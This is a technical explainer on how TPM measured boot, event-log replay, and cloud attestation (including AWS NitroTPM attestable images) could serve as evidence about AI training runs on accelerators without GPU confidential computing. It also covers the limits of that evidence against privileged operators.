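# TPM Measured Boot as Evidence for AI Training Runs on Hardware Without GPU Confidential Computing

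## Training claims and accelerators without a confidential mode

A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a security component in most servers that stores a record of the software the machine started with and can sign that record for a remote party. Measured boot is the startup process that creates the record. Both come from ordinary computer security, where a company may want to know that a laptop or server has not started with altered firmware. Their use as evidence about artificial intelligence is newer. A developer who has trained a model may have to convince a regulator, a customer or an auditor that the training happened as described.

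Such a developer can hand over a checkpoint, a saved file of the model's weights, which are the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Nothing in the file shows where it came from. In *Verifiable Training of AI Models*, a joint project of the Future of Life Institute and the startup Mithril Security, Aguirre and Millet (2024) explain that documentation is not enough, because a developer can submit a false or partial list of training data. An outsider cannot catch this by repeating the training, because the same code and data can yield different weights and a large run costs too much to repeat. They add that competitive pressure also gives developers reason to under-report how much training went into a product and how many unplanned changes it took to get it working. The evidence therefore has to be generated during training.

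The strongest evidence of that kind comes from accelerators, the chips that do most of the arithmetic, when they run in a confidential mode, in which they isolate the computation and sign a report about the isolation. Much training hardware lacks this mode, or its operators leave it off. Most of the evidence for those machines has to come from the host, the server around the accelerators, where the TPM is the main source.

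### Attestation

Attestation is a signed statement by a device about its identity and the software or firmware it has loaded. Its simplest component is the hash, a short value (typically 256 bits) computed from data of any length. Finding two different inputs with the same hash is infeasible. The hash of a 500-gigabyte checkpoint fits in 32 bytes, and altering a single weight changes it completely. A measurement is a hash of code, data or settings that a machine takes before using them. Only the holder of a private key can produce its digital signature on a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check that signature. A nonce is a random number used once, which prevents an old answer from passing as a new one.

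The prover is the party that makes a claim about a machine, and the verifier is the party or service that checks the evidence. In the usual exchange, which Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL*M*, describe before extending it to language models, the verifier sends a nonce *n* and the prover's hardware returns

σ = Sign(*sk*, *n* ‖ *m*)

where *m* is the measurement, ‖ joins the two strings end to end, and *sk* is a private key that ordinary software on the machine cannot read. The verifier checks the signature, checks a certificate from the manufacturer that the key belongs to a genuine device, confirms that *n* is the number it just sent, and looks up *m* among its reference values, the measurements it expects from approved software. Without the certificate, a program with a key of its own could imitate the chip. Without the nonce, a machine could replay an answer from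 before someone tampered with it. The component whose correct behaviour all of this assumes is the root of trust.

A valid answer establishes what the machine had loaded when it took the measurement, but not that the software was free of flaws or that nobody interfered with it afterwards. With training, the verifier may arrive months after the run, too late to have sent the nonce. Chantasantitam and colleagues have an initiator send it, a party that requests the operation and its evidence at the time and passes both on later. The verifier then depends on the initiator for assurance that the evidence was fresh.

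### Eight claims about a training run

The statement "we trained this model as described" bundles together several claims that need quite different evidence:

1. Named machines started named software.
2. A named training program ran.
3. The program read named settings and data.
4. It wrote a named checkpoint.
5. The checkpoint results from that program and data.
6. No training is missing from the account.
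7. The run used a stated amount of compute.
8. Nobody read or copied the weights or data.

Each name in these claims is a hash or a device key, so a relabelled file does not pass for the original. Claims 1 to 4 describe events, which a trustworthy log could in principle record, but claim 5 is about cause. A genuine training program can run on the declared data while another process alters the weights in GPU memory. The program will then write a checkpoint that satisfies claims 1 to 4, even though the declared training did not produce its weights.

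Claim 6 is a negative, and a record of one set of machines cannot establish it alone, because the developer may have trained the model earlier on unrecorded machines. Claim 7 has the same weakness if it covers all the compute that contributed to the model. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), a proposal for future hardware, sketches how both claims might be fully established. A guarantee processor accompanying the accelerators would attach a receipt to each intermediate result, stating how much computation had gone into it. The receipts could also carry hashes of the data. A verifier could follow the receipts back to the random weights from which training started and add up the computation. An unbroken chain back to random weights would establish claim 6, because no training of the model could have come before them.

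Claim 8 concerns secrecy. Even a perfect log of the run would not stop an administrator from copying the weights, so this claim requires isolation, or at least tight control over everyone with access.

### Four adversaries

The value of the evidence depends on who might want to falsify it. An outside intruder has no legitimate rights and gets in over the network, with whatever access a software flaw gives. The developer's own administrator can start any program, edit files and logs, and often choose what the machines boot. The cloud operator controls the layers beneath the developer's software: the firmware, the baseboard management controller (BMC, a small computer on the server board that manages the machine) and the hypervisor, the program that divides a server into virtual machines. An owner with physical access can open the case, tap the wiring or swap a device. The administrator, the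 cloud operator and the owner are all privileged operators, and in a company that trains in its own data centre they may report to the same manager.

For claims 1 to 7, the prover usually has the most reason to cheat. In claim 8, the developer is instead the likely victim. Confidential computing was developed for situations like claim 8, to protect an honest cloud customer from an operator who is under suspicion. Its guarantees do not automatically apply when the customer is the suspect.

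### What GPU confidential computing does on NVIDIA Hopper

The first commercial system of this kind came with NVIDIA's Hopper generation, whose best-known chip is the H100. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest public account of it. Researchers at IBM and Ohio State University pieced that account together from patents, open driver code and experiments.

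The GPU's confidential mode requires a confidential virtual machine on the main processor. Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP provides this by encrypting the virtual machine's memory with a key that the hypervisor never holds. A setting in a small memory chip attached to the GPU turns the mode on at the next reset. The GPU then starts only firmware signed by NVIDIA, reserves a large part of its memory (for example, 90 percent) as a protected region, and blocks direct access to that region from outside. It also hides most of its control registers from the host.

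Next, the GPU driver inside the virtual machine and the GPU agree on encryption keys through SPDM, a standard protocol that devices use to identify themselves and report on their firmware. Data for the GPU travels through a staging buffer in ordinary memory, where the host can see it only in encrypted form. The GPU also signs a report of its identity, firmware measurements and security settings with a key that traces back to one NVIDIA burned into the silicon. A verifier compares the report with NVIDIA's reference values before the virtual machine sends the GPU any work. When the GPU passes to another customer, it resets and wipes its memory.

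The design does not encrypt the GPU's own memory, because probing inside the chip package is considered impractical, and it does not protect against an operator switching the machine off. Much of the system is also closed. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a later version of the study, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) could not determine which of two security processors on the GPU produces the attestation report, because NVIDIA's patents conflict with a talk at its own conference. Both processors are inside the trusted boundary, so the answer does not affect security, but the uncertainty shows how much of the root of trust an outsider has to accept on NVIDIA's word.

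This arrangement can support most of the claims about training. Chantasantitam and colleagues ran training operations inside an Intel TDX virtual machine with an H100. Their software measures the program, its inputs and its outputs, and includes the GPU's report in the same signed evidence. Training usually draws records from a large dataset in random order, so they use a multiset hash, which does not depend on order. Common operations took less than 11 percent longer. This evidence covers claims 1 to 4 for the measured operation. Isolation adds support for claim 5, since the host cannot change the weights between the computation and the hashing. The evidence does not settle claim 6, because the developer can still train elsewhere first, and it does not prove that the training data were good, even if the confidential run was flawless.

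The developer's own administrator is harder to guard against than the cloud operator because the developer chooses the virtual machine's software image. An image that lets administrators log in and change a running job can still pass attestation. A verifier who suspects the developer therefore has to examine what the approved image allows, as well as check that its hash matches.

### Which accelerators lack the protection

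Current training hardware falls into three groups. The first is the A100 and older NVIDIA GPUs, which have no full confidential mode. NVIDIA built a forerunner for Ampere, the A100's generation, and tried it with Microsoft in a private preview. The forerunner could keep data secret but not code, and it protected the integrity of neither. A reply in the NVIDIA developer forum thread *About SPDM and Attestation on NVIDIA GPUs apart from the H100 CC?* describes it as more of a proof of concept. No software update will let these GPUs produce the signed report that an H100 can.

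Custom chips such as Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium have their own roots of trust, and the evidence an outside customer can get from them depends on the maker. These chips matter because some major developers say they train mainly on accelerators from companies other than NVIDIA, according to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025). *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes support for isolated execution on accelerators as inconsistent and hard to extend across training systems that mix several kinds of hardware.

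The remaining group has a confidential mode that is switched off, and support for that mode has expanded quickly. In August 2025, release notes from NVIDIA (2025) listed it for only one GPU at a time on both Hopper and the newer B200. Eight Hopper GPUs could work together only under a separate setting, Protected PCIe. NVIDIA's *Supported Platforms* list for confidential containers now includes several B200s working together. The Vera Rubin NVL72, which NVIDIA says is in full production, extends the protection to a whole rack.

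| NVIDIA hardware | One GPU | Several GPUs together |
|---|---|---|
| A100 and older | No | No |
| H100, H200 | Yes | Through Protected PCIe |
| B200 | Yes | Yes |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | Yes | 72 GPUs in one rack |

These advances have made outdated the statement in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) that GPU confidential computing does not yet support work on several GPUs. The paper also questions whether the technique is ready for runs across hundreds or thousands of accelerators, and this larger doubt is harder to dismiss. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, reports that current efforts concentrate on inference (running finished models) and lists training among the work still to do.

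### Why operators leave the mode off

Speed is the obvious reason to train without GPU confidential computing, which slows data movement much more than arithmetic. *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) measured matrix multiplication on NVIDIA's B300 at 0.998 times its normal speed with the protection on. In *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained models on four GPUs that each processed a share of the data and then exchanged results. With protection on, a training step took 8.68 times as long on average, and 41.6 times as long for the 2019 language model GPT-2-XL. Each exchange takes a series of hops between GPUs, with encryption and checking at both ends of every hop. The number of hops grows with the number of GPUs.

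The overhead of confidential mode is much lower on newer hardware. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compared runs with the mode on and off on one server with eight B200s, where encryption covers NVLink, the fast connection between the GPUs. Training a 41-billion-parameter model in a 16-bit format took 15.8 seconds per measured unit of work with the mode on and 13.95 with it off, or 13 percent longer. The overhead was 11 percent for a 43-billion-parameter model that uses only some of its parameters at a time. It rose to 24 percent in an 8-bit format, which speeds up the arithmetic and so leaves communication as a larger share of the work. Asad and Grunseid write for Confidential.ai, a company with an interest in the technology, but their results are less favorable than the 98 percent of normal performance that NVIDIA advertises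 for inference in *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* (2026). A 13 percent overhead would add 13 million dollars to a training run that would otherwise cost 100 million in machine time.

Large runs also spread over many servers, so the single-server figures are not an estimate for them. Network cards in a training cluster normally write straight into GPU memory, a technique called GPUDirect RDMA. Asad and Grunseid report that the confidential mode blocks this on their system, so data has to go from the GPU to its host processor, then to the other host and its GPU, through encrypted staging buffers at each end. In one of their tests, copy speed from host to GPU fell from 51.6 to 3.5 gigabytes per second. This matters little on a single server once the model has loaded, but a run across many servers could use the slow path to exchange results at every step, a case they did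 not measure. A newer standard, TDISP, would restore direct transfers by letting a GPU and a network card join the protected virtual machine directly, but both devices must support it, and it was not available on the system they tested.

There are also practical obstacles to using the mode. It deliberately disables detailed GPU profiling because timings can leak information, but engineers rely on those timings to tune large training runs. For confidential containers, NVIDIA requires every GPU on a host to be in the mode and to belong to the same virtual machine. Cloud services can support less than the hardware allows. Google Cloud's *Encrypt GPU workload data in use with Confidential GKE Nodes* limits each such node in its Kubernetes service to a single H100. Some training customers rent whole servers without a hypervisor, which until recently ruled out the confidential virtual machine that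 NVIDIA's design depended on.

NVIDIA addressed this last group on 21 October 2026 with Confidential Bare Metal, which removes one reason for leaving the protection off. According to Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026), a Chinese news report on the launch, it lets developers of frontier models run sensitive work on dedicated servers in other companies' data centres. However, its trust boundary is better suited to protecting a developer's weights than to letting an outsider check the developer. NVIDIA's documentation places the infrastructure owner outside the boundary and states that the tenant's host software and administrators "remain trusted". When the tenant is the AI developer, an outside verifier has most reason to doubt those administrators.

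On such servers, as on an A100 cluster, the verifier still needs evidence of what the host started and ran. The GPU cloud company Lambda, for example, already gives its bare-metal customers direct access to the TPM so that they can attest the machine's software themselves.

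## How measured boot produces a signed record of startup

In measured boot, each stage of startup hashes the next one and sends the hash to the TPM before letting it run. The TPM cannot observe startup directly, so the record depends on what this software reports. The *PC Client Platform Firmware Profile Version 1.06 Revision 52*, a 2023 specification from the Trusted Computing Group, the industry body that writes the TPM standard, sets out what the firmware must measure and where the results go.

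### From power-on to the operating system

The main processor and the TPM reset together at power-on. The specification forbids resetting the TPM alone, since that would clear the record while unrecorded software kept running. The processor first runs a small block of firmware called the core root of trust for measurement, and the specification requires that only the manufacturer be able to change it.

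The first block measures the rest of the server's main firmware, which gets memory, disks and devices ready. On modern machines this firmware follows the UEFI standard, though many people still call it the BIOS. The firmware measures its own settings, then any drivers that add-in cards supply for the main processor to run during startup.

The boot loader, the program that finds and starts the operating system, runs next. Linux servers often use two in a row, a small one named shim and a larger one named GRUB. NVIDIA's manual for its InfiniBand network switches gives a typical order in which UEFI measures shim, shim measures GRUB, and GRUB measures the kernel, the core of the operating system.

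GRUB also measures the initial file system and the kernel command line. The initial file system is a temporary set of files that the kernel uses to find and open the main disk. The command line is a string of settings. One option sets the first program Linux will run, and others turn off security features, so an approved kernel may behave very differently with an unapproved command line.

The training program is normally on the main disk, beyond the end of this chain. Most Linux distributions start their services with systemd, a suite of programs that can record the main file system's label and identifier. These stay the same when someone edits a file. However, systemd can also record a hash of the entire contents of a read-only disk image, so the evidence then covers every program in that image. Programs outside the image have to be measured after startup.

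### How one register holds many events

A standard TPM has only 24 PCRs, and a single one may have to account for dozens of events or even thousands. The TPM combines them with one rule:

PCR_new = H(PCR_old ‖ measurement)

To *extend* a register, the TPM appends the new measurement to the register's old value, hashes the result, usually with SHA-256 or SHA-384, and stores that hash as the new value. Software has no command for writing a chosen value into the boot registers, which return to zero only when the server resets.

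A toy hash makes the effect easy to check by hand. In this example, every measurement and register value has two digits. To extend the register, the TPM writes the old value followed by the new measurement as a four-digit number, divides it by 97 and keeps the remainder. The firmware's measurement is 41, the boot loader's is 17 and the kernel's is 68. The register starts at 00. The firmware's measurement makes the number 0041, which changes the register to 41. The boot loader's then makes 4117, which changes it to 43, and the kernel's makes 4368, which changes it to 03.

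| Events | After the first | After the second | After the third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41, 17, 68 (approved startup) | 41 | 43 | 03 |
| 41, 18, 68 (altered boot loader) | 41 | 44 | 06 |
| 41, 68, 17 (last two swapped) | 41 | 94 | 08 |

The first two rows have the same kernel, but their final values differ because the register carries the boot loader's measurement forward. The third row has the approved components in the wrong order.

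The toy hash is easy to cheat. An altered boot loader that finds the register at 44 could send 65 in place of the kernel's true measurement, because 4465 hashes to 03, the approved result. Finding such a substitute is infeasible with SHA-256. The loader can still report false hashes for everything that follows it, but it cannot remove its own hash, which the firmware sent to the TPM before the loader ran.

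### What the registers hold

The Trusted Computing Group assigns PCRs 0 to 7 to the firmware and leaves 8 to 15 to the operating system. The UAPI Group's *UAPI.7 Linux TPM PCR Registry* lists how Linux components use PCRs 8 to 15.

| PCR | Main contents on a Linux server |
|---|---|
| 0 | Main firmware code |
| 1 | Firmware settings and boot order |
| 2 | Drivers and programs from add-in cards |
| 3 | Settings and data for those drivers |
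| 4 | Boot loader code and boot attempts |
| 5 | Boot loader settings and the disk's partition table |
| 6 | Reserved for the manufacturer |
| 7 | Secure Boot settings and keys |
| 8 | GRUB's commands and the kernel command line |
| 9 | Files that GRUB read, including the kernel |
| 10 | Files measured after startup by IMA |
| 11 | Parts of a unified kernel image |
| 12 | Command line and settings from outside that image |

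A unified kernel image is a file that contains the kernel, the initial file system and usually the command line. Recording events across several registers lets an operator update the boot loader without changing the values for the main firmware.

The assignments above PCR 7 are only conventions. *Remote Integrity Verification of Network Devices Containing Trusted Platform Modules* (Fedorkow, Voit and Fitzgerald-McKay, 2024) suggests PCR 8 for the boot loader's measurements of code and PCR 9 for its measurements of configuration. GRUB does roughly the reverse, measuring command strings into PCR 8 and files into PCR 9 (TianoCore, *Other Trusted Boot chains*). A verifier therefore has to know which boot loader ran before it can interpret either register.

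The TPM does not check which program sends a measurement, so software that starts later could add events to the firmware's registers. To expose such additions, the firmware extends a fixed separator into each of PCRs 0 to 7 before the operating system takes over. Any event after the separator did not come from the normal firmware stage. If the firmware fails to measure its own main code, it must mark all eight registers with an error value.

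A manufacturer may give the server's owner a setting that turns measurement off. If the owner uses it, the firmware must disable the TPM and close off PCRs 0 to 7. Otherwise, later software could fill the empty PCRs with a false startup record. Owners may also be able to choose some optional measurements in PCR 1, but the firmware records which ones they selected.

### How a verifier knows that a real TPM signed

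Each TPM has an endorsement key, which is unique to the chip and usually comes with a certificate from the manufacturer. This key is normally used only for decryption. A second key, the attestation key, signs the quotes, and the verifier needs proof that both keys are in the same TPM.

To get this proof, the verifier encrypts a random secret so that only the holder of the endorsement key can recover it, and ties the encrypted message to a hash that identifies the attestation key. The TPM releases the secret only if it also holds that attestation key. If the verifier gets the right secret back, it can accept signatures from the attestation key as coming from a genuine TPM. Equipment makers can instead certify the attestation key at the factory, as Fedorkow and colleagues specify for routers and switches.

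The manufacturer's certificate identifies a chip, but Keylime's *Attestation Security*, part of the documentation for an open-source attestation system, warns that the endorsement key carries no information about the device that contains the TPM. An operator could therefore, in principle, present a quote from one server as evidence about another. To rule this out, the verifier needs either a certificate that links the key to a serial number or an inventory of keys that someone trustworthy compiled when the servers were installed.

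According to Broken by Design's *TPM2 Quote*, the signed structure contains:

- a fixed marker showing that the TPM itself generated the data,
- the name of the attestation key,
- data from the caller, where the verifier's nonce goes,
- the TPM's clock reading and its counts of resets and restarts,
- the TPM's firmware version,
- the list of selected PCRs and a single hash of their values.

The marker prevents a program on the host from assembling a false quote and having the TPM sign it as ordinary data, because the TPM will not use a restricted attestation key to sign outside data that begins with the marker. If quotes from the start and end of a long training run show the same counts, the server did not restart in between, though its software may have changed while it was running.

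### Replaying the event log

A quote contains one hash for all the selected registers, so the server also sends the register values and the event log. The log lists each measurement in order, with its register number and a description. The server can store the log in ordinary memory and send it over an untrusted network because the verifier checks it against the signature.

The verifier checks the quote's signature and nonce, then checks that the hash of the register values it received matches the hash in the quote. It then replays the log by setting its own copy of each register to the starting value and extending it with each logged measurement in order. In the toy example, a server that started the altered boot loader has a signed value of 06. If its administrator edits the log to show 17 instead of 18, the replay ends at 03, which doesn't match the signed value. Omitting an event also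 causes a mismatch, so the verifier needs every entry for a register before it can rely on any of them.

If the replay matches, the verifier reaches a verdict by comparing the individual hashes with its reference values. It should rely little on the descriptions beside them. Unmitigated Risk's *Why Nobody Can Verify What Booted Your Server*, an April 2026 article by a security engineer who has deployed measured boot at scale, points out that the hash chain does not cover event types and descriptions. Someone can therefore relabel an unknown kernel as an approved one without breaking the replay, but cannot give it the approved kernel's hash.

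A successful replay shows that the log matches the hashes the startup software sent to the TPM, but not that those hashes match the code that ran, which the TPM cannot check. If someone replaces the first block of firmware, the new block can send the TPM the original's hash and then run different code. Keylime's example server has a BMC that authenticates the firmware before loading it, which moves part of the trust from the firmware to the BMC.

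### Secure Boot blocks software and measured boot records it

Secure Boot is a separate UEFI feature. Before starting a boot program, the firmware checks the program's signature against lists of allowed and revoked keys, and it blocks the program if the check fails. Measured boot doesn't block programs, so a server with an unknown boot loader starts normally, and a verifier can detect the boot loader only by examining a quote.

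A measurement identifies software more precisely than a signature does. Secure Boot accepts any version that an allowed key has signed, including old versions with known flaws. Keylime's documentation reports that attackers have exploited this, and that vendors struggle to revoke the keys because many systems would then fail to boot. It recommends that verifiers check the boot loader's hash against a list of hashes of current versions instead of relying on Secure Boot.

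That advice matters even more when the verifier doubts the machine's owner, who can often switch Secure Boot off or add their own key to the allowed list. PCR 7 records both changes, so even a verifier who wants to rely on Secure Boot needs measured boot to learn which rules Secure Boot enforced.

### Starting a second chain after the firmware

The process described so far is a static launch, which begins at power-on. Its weakness is the amount of code it relies on. A flaw in any early driver can undermine every later measurement, and the verifier needs reference values for all of that code.

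A dynamic launch starts a new chain of measurements on a machine that is already running. Intel's version is Trusted Execution Technology (TXT), and AMD's uses the SKINIT processor instruction. Software places a small launch program in memory and executes a special instruction. The processor then halts its other cores, stops devices from writing to the launch program's memory, and resets a separate group of TPM registers. It sends the launch program's hash to the TPM and runs the program. The launch program measures the new kernel or hypervisor before handing control to it.

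TianoCore's *TCG Trusted Boot Chain in EDK II* lists PCRs 17 to 22 as the registers for dynamic launch. They contain all ones after an ordinary startup, and a dynamic launch resets them to zero before the first measurement. The TPM accepts the commands that start a dynamic launch only through an address range that the hardware reserves for this purpose, so ordinary software cannot fake one.

The Trusted Computing Group treats the static and dynamic chains as independent except for their shared TPM. A verifier who relies on the dynamic chain does not need reference values for the boot loader and most UEFI drivers. However, the processor's system management mode code stays in memory after startup and can interrupt the operating system with higher privileges, and the processor's microcode is part of the dynamic chain's root of trust. Dynamic launch also does not examine the firmware on GPUs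 or network cards.

### Why reference values are hard to get

A verifier can replay a log mechanically, but it also has to know which hashes to expect. For the operating system, the UAPI Group notes that the measurements of a unified kernel image in PCR 11 should be easy to calculate in advance, because they depend only on fixed parts of the file. A developer can give the image to an auditor, who can hash it without help from the training cluster.

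No comparable sources exist for firmware or for whole fleets. Unmitigated Risk's article states that nobody has built a public database of known-good TPM measurements, partly because there are so many combinations. A fleet with 3 firmware versions, 2 boot loaders, 4 kernels and 3 initial file systems has 3 × 2 × 4 × 3 = 72 valid sets of register values for one server model, and 360 for five models. Checking the log event by event requires only 3 + 2 + 4 + 3 = 12 approved hashes for the same components on one model. According to the article, large attestation services from Google, Microsoft and Intel take this approach.

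Sources disagree about how stable PCR values are on a single machine. Fedorkow and colleagues expect early startup to follow a fixed sequence, which would give one correct PCR value for each firmware version. Unmitigated Risk reports that drivers and devices can start in a different order from one boot to the next, even on identical hardware. The Trusted Computing Group requires firmware to keep its order from boot to boot, but products do not always follow the specification. For example, systemd's developers found that many firmware versions omit measurements of some hardware data, so they added their own. Fedorkow and colleagues write about routers and switches, where one vendor usually controls the whole product. A GPU server combines parts from several vendors, so Unmitigated Risk's account is probably the better guide.

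Many firmware events are also hard to interpret. The log entry for a block of firmware has often contained only a memory address and a length, though the 2023 specification adds a description. Unmitigated Risk reports that Intel documents some measurements only under a confidentiality agreement, and that Dell puts undocumented configuration data into PCR 6. Most manufacturers do not publish signed reference values, although standard formats for them exist.

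One exception is the firmware vendor Dasharo, which documents its measurements so that users can reconstruct the register values. Another is NVIDIA, whose *TPM Reference Measurements* describes signed-off values that the company publishes with each release for its own systems. These values cover only registers that stay the same across units and configurations. For the switch trays in its racks, NVIDIA currently supports attestation of PCRs 0 and 7, which cover the main firmware and the Secure Boot settings but not the kernel that started.

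Most organisations instead record the values from a machine they believe to be clean and treat those as correct. This works for a company checking its own servers. But if an outside verifier takes the values from the AI developer it is examining, a match shows only that the servers are consistent with what the developer supplied.

### NVIDIA's check for GPU clusters

NVIDIA's Infra Controller, an open-source system for managing bare-metal servers in AI data centres, uses these methods. NVIDIA's *Overview* (2026) gives "The machine is untrustworthy" as its first operating principle. NVIDIA has tried the software on its own DGX H100 and GB200 systems and on servers from Dell, Lenovo and others. The check needs a TPM in the host but no confidential mode on the GPU.

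NVIDIA's *Measured Boot Attestation* (2026) describes the procedure. When a server joins the cluster, it starts a small maintenance system named scout. Scout sends the TPM's endorsement key certificate to the controller, which checks it against manufacturers' certificates that an administrator has installed. The controller then issues a challenge, and scout returns the solution with the PCR values. If everything matches, scout receives credentials for further communication; otherwise, it tries again once a minute for up to ten years.

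The controller takes its reference values from a machine's first measurements rather than from the manufacturer. This policy, known as trust on first use, assumes that the machine is clean at that point. The controller groups the values by vendor, product name and BIOS version. One example is Lenovo's ThinkSystem SR670 V2, a GPU server from the A100's generation, with BIOS version U8E122J-1.51. Each group can have several approved sets of values, and a set from one machine can be used to approve others of the same type. If the first machine already had altered firmware, the controller could therefore accept the same alteration across the group.

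NVIDIA warns that PCR values can change quite often, and advises administrators to study past reports and select registers that are stable enough to monitor. Administrators can approve a new set of values once, or set the controller to approve everything automatically for one machine, one group or the whole site. NVIDIA's example of a site-wide rule uses PCRs 0, 3, 5 and 6. In the sample log on the same page, from a Dell server, PCRs 3 and 6 contain only separators, and PCR 5 contains a separator and the handover to the operating system. Of these four registers, only PCR 0 describes any software. NVIDIA says to use automatic approval with caution because it accepts any values in the selected registers.

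The sample log also shows that Secure Boot and protection against direct memory access by devices were both off. One log is not enough to tell how common these settings are in working clusters. But a machine can match its own earlier measurements while both protections are off, so an outsider should ask for the log itself.

The timing of the check limits its value as evidence about training. The check runs when a server joins the cluster and again when a customer returns it. Both times the server is running scout, and the customer's operating system starts and runs between the checks. A passing result is good evidence that the server has a genuine TPM and that the monitored parts of its startup match an approved earlier state. This helps a data centre detect firmware changes left by a previous customer. It supports the first of the eight claims for the maintenance system, but not for the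 system that trained the model.

An outside verifier would need the full event log, reference values from an independent source, and a quote that the TPM produced with a fresh nonce while the training system was running. Without all three, the evidence offers little protection against a privileged operator, who may have chosen the first measurement and approved every later change.

### Firmware outside UEFI

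NVIDIA also states that its check is unsuitable for monitoring firmware outside UEFI. The chain covers the code that the server's main processor runs, but a GPU, a network card and a BMC each run their own firmware on their own processors. When a card supplies a startup driver for the main processor, the UEFI firmware measures that driver into PCR 2. The code that runs on the card itself may never pass through the host, so someone could replace it without changing any PCR.

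The Trusted Computing Group's specification partly closes this gap. It requires the host's firmware to try to detect separate computers such as the BMC and record their presence. It also recommends that the host's firmware measure the firmware of embedded devices that can report it through SPDM, and the group says it may make this mandatory. NVIDIA's data processing units, which are network cards with a full computer on board, have no TPM, and the Infra Controller's measured boot does not support them.

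For a training run, the omission includes the accelerators and network cards. It can also weaken the evidence about the host. On a server with the Dell sample's settings, where protection against direct memory access is off, a device with malicious firmware could alter the kernel in memory after GRUB had measured it, and the quote would still contain the approved kernel's hash.

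## Virtual TPMs and attestable images in the cloud

Every check on a quote depends on the TPM signing only the values in its registers. Whoever makes or runs the TPM could break that assumption, so relying on a quote means trusting them to be honest and competent. In the cloud, this is usually the cloud provider.

### Who could forge a quote

When the TPM is a separate chip on the server board, its manufacturer burns in the endorsement key, according to Microsoft's account of TPM attestation. The manufacturer could forge quotes by certifying a key that it keeps, and anyone who extracted a key from a chip could forge them too. An owner with physical access can use the board's wiring to send false measurements to a genuine chip, so they may not need to forge anything.

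A firmware TPM is a program that does the same job inside a protected part of the main processor. Intel and AMD both offer one. The processor's maker supplies the program and certifies its key, so the maker could forge a quote, as could someone who broke into the protected part. This design has no exposed wiring between TPM and processor, but the TPM's security depends on that of a much more complicated chip.

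A virtual TPM is software that a cloud provider runs for a virtual machine. It holds the keys and registers, and the provider vouches for them. The provider is therefore technically able to sign a quote for a machine that never existed.

| Type of TPM | Location of the private key | Who vouches for the key | Who could forge a quote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate chip | Inside the chip | Chip maker | Chip maker, or someone who extracts the key |
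| Firmware TPM | Protected part of the main processor | Processor maker | Processor maker, or someone who breaks into that part |
| Virtual TPM | Cloud provider's software | Cloud provider | Cloud provider, or someone who takes over that software |

A virtual TPM may nevertheless give better evidence against a dishonest developer than a chip in the developer's own data centre. A cloud customer has full control inside its virtual machine but cannot reach the virtual TPM's keys or open the server's case. This arrangement helps a verifier who suspects the developer but trusts the cloud company. The advantage disappears when the developer is also the cloud company, as when Google trains its models in its own data centres.

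### Building an image that a verifier can check

Amazon's cloud division, AWS, launched EC2 instance attestation on 23 September 2025 (AWS, 2025). It works on the virtual machines AWS rents out, called instances, including some with GPUs and AI chips. Before this, customers could set up an instance to keep their own administrators out, but they could not verify that a running instance had that setup. EC2 instance attestation combines NitroTPM, a virtual TPM, with attestable images, which are disk images with a few hashes that represent their entire contents.

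AWS's *Attestable AMIs* describes building an image with Amazon Linux 2023 and the open-source tool KIWI NG. The customer lists the software, kernel settings and scripts in a description file, and KIWI NG produces the image from it. The root file system uses erofs, a read-only format. Programs can still write files while the instance runs, but those files stay in memory and are lost at restart, so the instance always starts from the same state.

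The image uses dm-verity, a Linux kernel feature that reduces a whole file system to one hash, because a read-only format would not stop someone from editing the disk image before the instance starts. dm-verity divides the file system into blocks, typically of 4,096 bytes, and hashes each one. It then packs the hashes into new blocks and hashes those, repeating until a single hash remains.

A block holds 128 hashes of 32 bytes each. An 8-gibibyte file system has 2,097,152 blocks, and their hashes fill 16,384 blocks. The hashes of those blocks fill 128 more, and the hashes of those 128 fill one last block, whose hash is the root hash. When a program reads part of a file, the kernel hashes the block that contains it and checks the result up through the tree to the root hash. If one byte has changed, the read fails. These checks continue for as long as the instance runs, whereas measured boot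 hashes a component only once.

The build writes the root hash into the kernel command line and produces a unified kernel image. The nitro-tpm-pcr-compute tool then calculates the reference values from that file before any instance starts. An auditor who has the image can repeat the calculation.

### Three registers for a whole image

A verifier checks an attestable image using PCRs 4, 7 and 12, according to AWS's *NitroTPM Attestation Document contents*. PCR 4 covers the programs that the virtual machine's UEFI firmware starts. For an attestable image, this is the unified kernel image, which contains the root hash, so PCR 4 indirectly covers every file in the file system. PCR 12 covers the command line that the boot program receives from outside.

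If an administrator changes one line of the training script in an approved image by editing only the disk, the changed block no longer matches the hash tree and the kernel can't read it. They could rebuild the tree and put the new root hash in the unified kernel image, but that changes PCR 4. They could instead leave the unified kernel image unchanged and supply the new root hash on an external kernel command line, but that changes PCR 12. A verifier who checks both registers can detect either change.

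PCR 7 records the Secure Boot policy and suits customers who update their images often. The customer signs each boot file and sets the instance to accept only the customer's certificate, so PCR 7 stays the same across updates. However, old images signed with the same key also pass until the customer changes the certificate. PCRs 4 and 12 are better evidence about a training run because they identify a particular image, while PCR 7 identifies only the holder of a signing key, who would often be the developer under examination.

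In NitroTPM, the firmware registers (PCRs 0 and 1) always contain constant values. This lets AWS update its early boot code without breaking customers' checks, but customers cannot see the updates. If AWS replaced that code with a version that reported false hashes for everything after it, all the registers could still match their expected values.

### The signed document

Software on the instance can request an attestation document, which the Nitro hypervisor signs. AWS's *Validate a NitroTPM Attestation Document* lists the document's fields, which include the PCR values at that moment, a timestamp in milliseconds and an identifier for the hypervisor that issued it. The requester can add a nonce, a public key and up to 1,024 bytes of other data. The document's certificate chain leads to an Amazon root certificate that is valid for 30 years.

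The signed time helps a verifier who arrives too late to have sent a nonce, because the developer can store the document but cannot change its date. However, AWS tells verifiers to require certificates that are valid on the day of the check, so a late verifier would have to depart from its instructions. AWS also tells verifiers to turn off the usual check against lists of revoked certificates, so they need another way to learn of a compromised key.

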